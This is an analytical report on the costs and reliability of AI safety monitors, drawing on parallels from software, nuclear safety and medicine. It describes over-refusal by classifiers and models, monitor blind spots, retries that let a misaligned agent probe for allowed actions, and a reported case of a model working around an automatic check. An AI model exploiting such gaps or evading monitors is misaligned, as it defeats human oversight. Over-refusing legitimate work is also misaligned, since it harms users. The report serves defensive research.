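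These results are good evidence for choosing calls by their expected benefit, but the predictions are rough. The rank correlation between predicted and true delegation value was only 0.33 for the strong judge and 0.57 for the weak one. A 35% budget is also large compared with the 5.5% that Anthropic's cascade passes on. The predictor is specific to one judge, so a developer who replaces the judge will probably need to retrain the predictor.

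### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee held in the researchers' own tests. They split the data at random 500 times and asked for an accuracy of at least 80%, allowing a 10% chance of failure. The method's threshold fell short of 80% accuracy in 5.6% of trials. A threshold chosen without the statistical test, just because it looked good enough on the same data, fell short in 43.6%.

However, the method couldn't certify any threshold in a third of the trials, and returned none. When it did return one, it called the judge on 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach.

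Accuracy is the wrong thing to guarantee when harm is rare. The test data had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so a system couldn't reach 80% accuracy without catching many of the high-stakes ones. But if one task in 500 is harmful, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.8% accurate. A developer would want to guarantee the share of harmful cases caught instead. Showing with 90% confidence that a system catches at least 99% of them takes at least 230 independent harmful test cases, and with only 230 the system must catch every one.

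The guarantee also assumes that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Its probability accounts for an unlucky draw, but not for a change in the distribution. In the Gemini study, a probe that missed 10% of short harmful prompts missed 88% of long ones. A cascade calibrated on short prompts could have had a strong guarantee that no longer applied once users began pasting in whole code repositories.

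A developer would quickly notice a broken budget guarantee because the bill would go up, but a broken error guarantee can go unnoticed for a long time. The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is especially doubtful for a misaligned model, which might favour the kinds of harm that the monitors miss.

### Harm that the first stage clears

In the example, the probe clears 2 of the 20 harmful tasks. The judge never reads them, so even a perfect judge would leave the cascade's catch rate at 90%. In general,

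cascade's catch rate ≤ 1 − share of harmful cases that the first stage clears

A better judge improves decisions only on inputs in the middle band. If the probe clears nearly all examples of a new kind of harm, as the averaging probes did with long prompts, the cascade misses them too.

The developer can catch more harmful tasks by lowering the clearing threshold, but this costs more. Suppose a lower threshold halves the share of harmful tasks that the probe clears, from 10% to 5%, but raises the share of harmless tasks sent to the judge from 5% to 20%. The cascade's catch rate then rises from 84% to 88.5%, or about one more harmful task a day, and the daily cost rises from $11 to $41. The extra $30 is probably worth paying if the additional task caught is a theft of customer records, and the $41 total is still far below $200.

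If the first stage is poor, there may be no good threshold. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a lightweight filter in front of a model that detects pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages. Across 2,364 pages, any setting that kept nearly all the true overlays also sent nearly all the traffic to the second model. A setting that halved the traffic missed about a third of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on everything when misses matter, and using the cascade only to cope with peaks in demand.

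Choosing cases by delegation value reduces the problem because the system can send the judge a case that the safety probe got wrong with high confidence, as in the conversation about the damaged car. But both probes read the same activations. If those contain no usable sign of the harm, or if the training data included nothing similar, the predictor has no basis for calling the judge.

Another safeguard is to send the judge a random sample of the cleared cases. This gives every harmful case some chance of a second look, and the model can't predict which cases will be chosen, but the protection is weak when harm is rare. A 1% sample in the example covers about 95 of the 9,478 cleared tasks and would include one of the two harmful ones about once every fifty days. A developer can learn much faster by collecting harmful test cases that the probe clears and running the judge on those. If the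 judge catches most of them, the probe's clearing threshold is probably too high. If the judge misses them too, the developer needs a different kind of monitor.

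## What monitoring costs in ordinary use

Cascades make monitoring cheaper to run, but monitors can still block or slow harmless work and take up people's time. Figures from live services suggest that the computing cost can now be very small. False alarms and demands on people's attention are harder to limit.

### How developers can measure usefulness

The most direct way to measure how monitors affect ordinary use is to run the same harmless tasks with and without them and compare how many the agent completes. If it finishes 900 of 1,000 tasks without monitors and 882 with them, the monitors have reduced the number of tasks it completes by 2%. A count of blocked actions can't replace this test, because an agent may get around a mistaken block in seconds or lose hours of work to it.

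Other measures show where the loss comes from: the false-alarm rate, the delay to harmless work, the added computation (usually given as a percentage of the computation used by the model itself) and the hours people spend on review. The average delay can mislead, since one action that waits overnight for a reviewer may hold up a whole project.

It also matters whether a rate is per action or per task. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, at random. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions to finish a task then has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) of being wrongly blocked at least once.

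A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In *BioFirewall* (2026), AI models asked to screen biological sequences sometimes refused to look at them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sonnet also refused 38% of the harmless sequences, compared with 6.6% for Opus. A laboratory that relied on Sonnet would lose more than a third of its legitimate work for little or no extra safety.

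Refusals also make catch rates harder to compare. In the same tests, the catch rate differed by roughly a factor of ten depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as detections or left them out.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful. Monitor B, from the detection-theory examples, catches 60% of harmful cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the system acts only when both A and B flag an action, it catches 48% of harmful cases with a 0.05% false-alarm rate. Assume a person needs five minutes to check each flag.

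| Rule | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 6 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,670 | 834 hours |
| Both A and B | about 5 | about 500 | 1 in 105 | 42 hours |

B alone finds about one more harmful action but takes nearly 800 more hours of review. If the company has only 42 hours for review, B alone does worse, because reviewers could open only about 500 of its flags, and a random 500 would contain a harmful action less than a third of the time.

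With a base rate π, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

When real flags are a small minority, the share of flags that are real is close to πc/f, where π is the base rate, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising B's catch rate from 60% to 100% would therefore improve this share by a factor of 1.7 at most, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would improve it by a factor of nearly 20.

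Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago with intrusion detectors, which search a computer's records for signs of a break-in. The classic paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), describes a hypothetical small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. A detector that catches all 20 of these records still needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% are real.

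The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on an intrusion detector, and he doubted that designers could get it low enough.

Combining monitors partly answers his doubt, but the 0.05% in the example assumes that A's and B's false alarms are independent. If A also flags every harmless action that B flags, requiring both monitors to flag an action would still leave 10,000 false alarms.

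### Refusals and computation in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The classifiers guard against misuse by people, so their catch rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch a misaligned model. Their running costs are more relevant, because any monitor that checks all of a model's traffic has the same kinds of cost.

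Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the first version (2025) that a prototype refused too many harmless queries and used too much computation to be practical. The improved version had one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic tested, was not statistically significant.

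The 2026 version is the cascade of a probe and a classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and about 1% of added computation, and calls the change in refusals an 87% drop. But the old figure is an increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the new one is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues give a better comparison, with refusal rates on live traffic for four arrangements:

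| Arrangement | Refusals on live traffic | Computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first arrangement and the last. Computation fell by more than 96%, which is the more impressive result. Replacing the small first classifier with a probe may have made the system somewhat less useful, because refusals rose from 36 to 50 per 100,000 queries. But the rows may not cover the same traffic, so a difference of this size could have another cause.

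Developers partly determine the refusal rate by setting the threshold. The researchers set the thresholds for the first two arrangements so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A developer who tunes a monitor on a public dataset can therefore expect the refusal rate in use to match only roughly.

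The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without affecting the replies. This measures how often the system would refuse, but not how users would react. The figure also covers all queries, including harmful ones, so some of the 500 flags per million queries were presumably correct. That makes 0.05% close to an upper limit on the share of harmless queries refused.

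Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 but measured refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run. The same classifier would be a larger percentage of Sonnet's cost.

### Costs that fall on specialists

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent wrongful refusals for a small group of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of their classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two exams. This version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from a general exam and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions. If expert chemistry made up one query in 1,000, refusing 26% of those queries would add only about 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but a chemist would find the model almost unusable for some work.

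Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same protection, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough at chemistry. The lower running costs of cheap monitors are therefore worth less when the users are specialists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Developers should therefore report false-alarm rates separately for the groups whose ordinary work most resembles harmful use.

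### Blocked actions in a coding agent

For control, the closest published example is the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, an AI judge makes most of those decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system avoids unnecessary checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. For all other actions, the judge first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. It reasons step by step only if that answer is to block.

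On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Using both stages lowered this to 0.4%, but more harmful actions got through. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

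The system also makes each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every block ended the session, even a 0.4% false alarm rate would cut many long tasks short. However, retries give a misaligned agent several chances to find an action the judge will allow, which is a good reason to keep the limits low.

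False alarms are much more common when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but what the agent could touch was deliberately left ambiguous. Across 253 actions, the system wrongly blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and missed 81% of the harmful ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures of 0.4% and 17%. But a user who often gives vague instructions should expect more false alarms and more missed harmful actions than Anthropic's figures suggest.

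There is less evidence about completed work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). However, the people who chose auto mode may already have been heavier users. The company also cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the monitor works without slowing legitimate tasks. That figure can't establish this because it counts mistaken blocks along with correct ones.

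### Human reviewers who approve almost everything

At five minutes a flag, one person can check 96 flags in an eight-hour day, and a company's agents can take far more actions than that in minutes. Reviewers can go faster by paying less attention, and false alarms make this more likely. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to investigate each one. He mentions security lore that intruders should bypass an alarm system in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms. He had no measurements, but Anthropic has since run an experiment on a similar effect.

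The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

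The testers would also have added little as a second monitor. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

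Anthropic has an interest in this result because auto mode is its product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their mistakes couldn't destroy anything they owned, and developers might check commands more carefully when their own database is at risk. The study is still good evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes an action safe.

Behaviour in real use fits the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because they find plans worth reading, though they may also reject safe plans they dislike.

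Many users bypass or turn off permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. A monitor that interrupts people too often can therefore lose its safety benefit as well as its usefulness.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

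These findings concern fatigue more than automation bias, because the testers saw no monitor verdicts that could have swayed them. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases gets fewer requests, which should reduce fatigue, but may defer to the monitor's explanation of each one. A developer could measure both effects by planting known harmful cases in the review queue, some with a reassuring verdict attached.

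Monitoring is safest when people have few alerts to review. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system.

### Users' reactions as a signal

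The monitors described so far all read something the model wrote, did or computed. A user's reply comes from outside the model and takes no extra work to collect. Sheahan's method for finding unanticipated failures, which OpenAI published in January 2026, relies on these replies. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. They then assessed whether something the model did wrong might explain the change, and grouped the problems into themes.

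Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is still a weak sign of a violation. If 2% of other conversations contain a violation, about 4% of these do, so flagging every one as a violation would be wrong about 96% of the time. The method therefore uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

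Some of the problems it found would be hard to spot from the model's output alone. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro (a small program) to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that deleted the rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user then complained of losing everything. The code did what it appeared to do, so the mistake was clear only from the complaint. In another conversation, the model kept promising for hours to deliver work that it couldn't do in the background.

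The judges also noticed nuisances, such as a conversation in which the model ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. A developer could use the same search to check whether a monitor's interruptions annoy people.

The judges read conversations afterwards, so they don't delay or block anyone's work, but they can't prevent the first case of harm. They also depend on the user sounding unhappy. In one conversation, the model polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges looked at it only because the user sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

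GPT-5's ratings of how serious a problem was were closer to human experts' ratings than those of the older o3 and o1. GPT-5 also had a better balance between catching problems and raising false alarms. But OpenAI's test set contained a higher share of problematic conversations than real traffic does, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use.

### What the published records leave out

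Records of ordinary use provide much more evidence about false alarms than about missed harm. If every monitor clears a harmful action, its record looks the same as a harmless action's until somebody notices the damage. Reporting that nearly all cleared actions were harmless doesn't help, because that is true of any monitor when harm is rare.

Anthropic's 52 cases have the same weakness. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the AI judge is also more likely to miss the unnoticed cases, its true miss rate is above 17%.

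OpenAI said in IT Brief UK that its coding monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is an easy test, because employees report what they can see. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which could mean that no serious misbehaviour happened or that the monitor missed it.

Companies also choose what to publish, and their figures rarely measure the same thing. Anthropic reports shares of queries for its classifiers and shares of actions for Claude Code, while OpenAI reports the number of alerts among whole agent runs. The error rates for Google's Gemini probes come from test prompts. Readers can't use these figures to determine which company's monitoring is best. For a fair comparison, each company would have to report how many cases it monitored, how many it flagged and how many flags reviewers confirmed, along with the computation and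 review hours, all for the same period and thresholds.

Even that would not count the cases the monitors missed, so someone has to examine traffic that the monitors cleared. OpenAI now lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors. But a random audit would find rare harm very slowly, as random second checks do in a cascade.

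## What independent checks have achieved in software, nuclear safety and medicine

AI companies have only a few years of monitoring records, and those records rarely include harm that every monitor missed. Software engineers, nuclear engineers and doctors have combined imperfect checks for decades, and some have counted how often the checks failed together. Extra checks usually helped, but often much less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

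Nuclear engineers organise their safeguards by the principle of defence in depth. Its five levels first appeared in the 1988 report INSAG-3, according to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017). The levels are to prevent faults, control the ones that occur, contain the accidents the plant's designers planned for, limit the damage from worse ones, and protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

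The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are each safeguard's weaknesses, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, and their misses are independent, one hazard in a thousand gets through all three. But similar safeguards tend to have the same weaknesses, so more hazards get through.

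### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, teams that don't communicate each write a version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that condition in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports on 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote one version. The program checked radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle, to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

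Every version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers gave each version a different set, so that this screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from that program's.

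The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed 0.07% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

To find out whether chance could explain this, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no version fails a test and that exactly one does are

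P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

The probability that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n tests, the expected number of joint failures is nP. If K is the actual number, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that about 127 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent. The actual number was ten times as high. The z value was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

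This calculation treats every input as equally difficult, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder for everybody. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. This oversight caused one version to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of which were among the 231. The shared faults that the researchers had found by then all involved programs from both universities, even though the universities were 3,000 miles apart.

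Voting would still have helped a lot. Based on the published counts, a version picked at random fails about 702 tests in a million, while a majority of a random group of three fails on about 37. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions failed independently, the group would fail on only about one test in a million, a reduction of more than 600 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

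Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as blaming a casual programming process, classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. The critics also cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote flight-control software. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

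Counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had seen this happen in their own programs, and they found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures coincided. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. The complaint about students also applied to the UCLA study.

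*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA project led by David Eckhardt, is the best answer to the critics. The project group, which included John Kelly, one of those critics, tested 20 versions of a program from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that their failures were not independent. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 0.6% of inputs for single versions to 0.02% for groups of three.

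Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, such as the aviation standard of at most one critical failure in a billion hours, but they never claimed it was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at that level of reliability. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can run the system long enough to check.

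*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Five agent systems wrote programs in three languages, and 48 versions passed the screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the researchers present as strong evidence for the method.

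That average combines two problems, and voting solved only one of them. One version failed 10,469 tests, but no group of three versions failed more than 419, because the other two versions in its group could outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 tests on average, which suggests that nearly all of them had a majority with the same mistake. The most common shared mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

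Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A developer could similarly pause an agent when two monitors disagree, but this would not stop harm that both monitors miss.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In nuclear safety, a common-cause failure occurs when a shared cause disables two or more components at about the same time. Such failures are so rare that nine countries pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,197 events in which a shared cause disabled or weakened several components. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed completely. Groups of emergency diesel generators failed this way 36 times in 7,259 years of combined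 operation, or about once every 200 years per group.

The main causes of these complete failures were human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing defects. For example, a wrong maintenance instruction can disable every generator in a plant, however well built they are.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes in a calculation. Let Q be the probability that one safeguard fails when needed, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables all the safeguards. The probability that two safeguards both fail is then approximately

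βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11%, which is about 11 times as high.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
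|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |

When β, the share of failures with a shared cause, is 10%, adding a third safeguard hardly reduces the risk, while halving β nearly halves it. When failures are this rare, β almost equals the correlation between the safeguards' failures. A β of 10% is therefore optimistic for AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 in the panel of nine.

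The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. Engineers who need more detail use the alpha-factor model, which has separate fractions for failures of two components, three components and so on. The numbers in both models come from operating records. AI developers have no comparable records of monitors failing together, so for now any value of β they choose is mostly a guess.

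### What diversity buys

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers components likely to fail together if they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Engineers try to make backup components differ in these ways. They might drive one pump with electricity and another with steam, buy components from two suppliers so that one design mistake doesn't affect them all, or put backup equipment in separate buildings so that one fire can't destroy it all.

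At Fukushima in 2011, engineered systems coped well with conditions far beyond what they were designed for, according to NEI Magazine, but the tsunami overwhelmed many of them at once. It disabled most of the emergency generators or the equipment that distributed their power. One air-cooled generator kept working and supplied two of the six reactors because it was in a different building, while an extra generator in a flooded basement would have been useless.

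Engineers can rarely measure how much diversity reduces risk, because complete failures are uncommon. Software experiments provide more data, and the measured benefits of using different suppliers and tools are modest. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, which can happen when both contain the same geometry mistake, since changing the language doesn't prevent it.

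In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models solve 224 programming problems. They calculated how much voting among the programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement voting delivered. Overall, groups of three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of it, while groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. Using several models is therefore worthwhile, but voting still does not deliver most of the calculated improvement. Voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 88% to 91%.

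Checks that use different evidence can do much better. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. MRI can show tumours that are hard to see on an X-ray, but it may also be the better test for these women, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using different evidence. For a cascade of monitors, the result supports rechecking the riskiest cleared cases with a different kind of monitor.

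### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has long used double checks. In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram, and an arbitration step settles disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers and the full process caught 73.9%, with about the same false-alarm rate. If two such readers made independent errors, at least one would flag 87% of cancers. Arbitration may account for part of the shortfall from 87%, since it can dismiss a correct flag.

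An AI system and a radiologist can catch different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared first readers with an AI system set to match their catch rate. Of 2,033 cancers, the AI system caught 1,292 and the first readers caught 1,291. These included cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed only later, of which the AI system caught 126 and the first readers 39. This comparison favours the AI system, because the radiologists' own process determined which cancers counted as missed. Even so, the 126 cancers show that the system could help catch some that screening misses, if radiologists acted on its flags.

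An AI system may lead radiologists to dismiss a correct suspicion. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists on 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they caught 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had caught without it. False alarms also fell, from 124 to 53, so the radiologists had become less willing to flag anything. Nobody could have calculated these changes from the separate error rates of the radiologists and the AI system.

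A randomised trial avoids the problem by testing the whole arrangement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the detection figures from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

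| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI support, the rate is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The researchers needed the interval cancers to count what each system missed. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

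The 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% drop. England's new trial of AI-aided screening is smaller, at nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

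The higher catch rate may also overstate the benefit of AI support. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might safely have been left until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. A monitor's catch rate could similarly rise because it flagged more minor violations, even if it still missed the serious ones.

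A strength of the trial is that its result already includes the cancers that both the AI system and the radiologists miss, and any influence they have on each other, so nobody had to estimate these separately. An AI developer could copy the design by randomly assigning each of its agents' tasks to one of two monitoring systems and counting the damage that people later discover under each. This would work for harm that eventually becomes obvious, such as a broken payments system, but not as well for the theft of customer records, which might never be discovered. The trial would also have to be very large if serious harm is much rarer than breast cancer.

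### Accidents and deliberate evasion

Nothing being checked in these fields, such as a tumour or a pump, was trying to avoid detection. The programming experiments used random inputs. In the experiment with AI programmers, most of the groups that failed did so on only about 0.04% of inputs, but someone who knew the shared mistake and could choose the inputs could make those groups fail every time.

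Nuclear security has to stop human intruders, and Gregoire notes in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that its layers of protection are not independent. Failure rates from accidents are therefore a reasonable guide to how often monitors will miss a model's honest mistakes, but they probably understate how often monitors would miss a misaligned model that knew the monitors' shared weaknesses.

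## Judging safety on the assumption that the model is misaligned

An average catch rate is the wrong measure of safety against a misaligned model because it depends on the mix of harmful cases, which the model could control.

A model can look for gaps in a safety system without wanting to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that a long-running model had worked around an automatic check and had openly said so to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI, which had paused internal use of the model, concluded that such a model "can learn the blind spots of an approval system" to reach its goals.

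### The worst-case catch rate

Let cₖ be the share of harmful cases of kind k that the combined system catches, and wₖ the share of all harmful cases that are of that kind. Then

average catch rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

worst-case catch rate = the smallest cₖ

The average catch rate can't fall below the smallest cₖ, whatever mix of kinds the model attempts. It equals the smallest cₖ if the model always attempts the kind the system catches least often. A developer can therefore count on this worst-case catch rate without forecasting the model's behaviour, as long as the list of kinds is complete.

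Suppose a system uses two new monitors, both AI judges with independent errors. Judge A catches 95% of data leaks and 20% of sabotage, while judge B catches 30% of data leaks and 90% of sabotage. Each also catches 20% of fraud. The system acts when either judge flags a case.

| Kind of harm | Judge A | Judge B | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 95% | 30% | 96.5% |
| Sabotage | 20% | 90% | 92% |
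| Fraud | 20% | 20% | 36% |

The pair misses a leak only if both judges miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.05 × 0.70 = 96.5% of leaks. The same calculation gives 92% for sabotage. If these were the only kinds of harm, the worst-case catch rate would be 92%, compared with 20% for A alone and 30% for B alone. The pair does well because the judges have different response patterns (how often they flag each kind of case). Two copies of A would catch only 36% of sabotage, even if their errors were independent.

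Both judges are poor at catching fraud, which lowers the worst case to 36%. The average over the three kinds, if they are equally common, is still 75%. The 36% figure assumes that the judges miss different frauds. If they always miss the same ones, the worst case is 20%.

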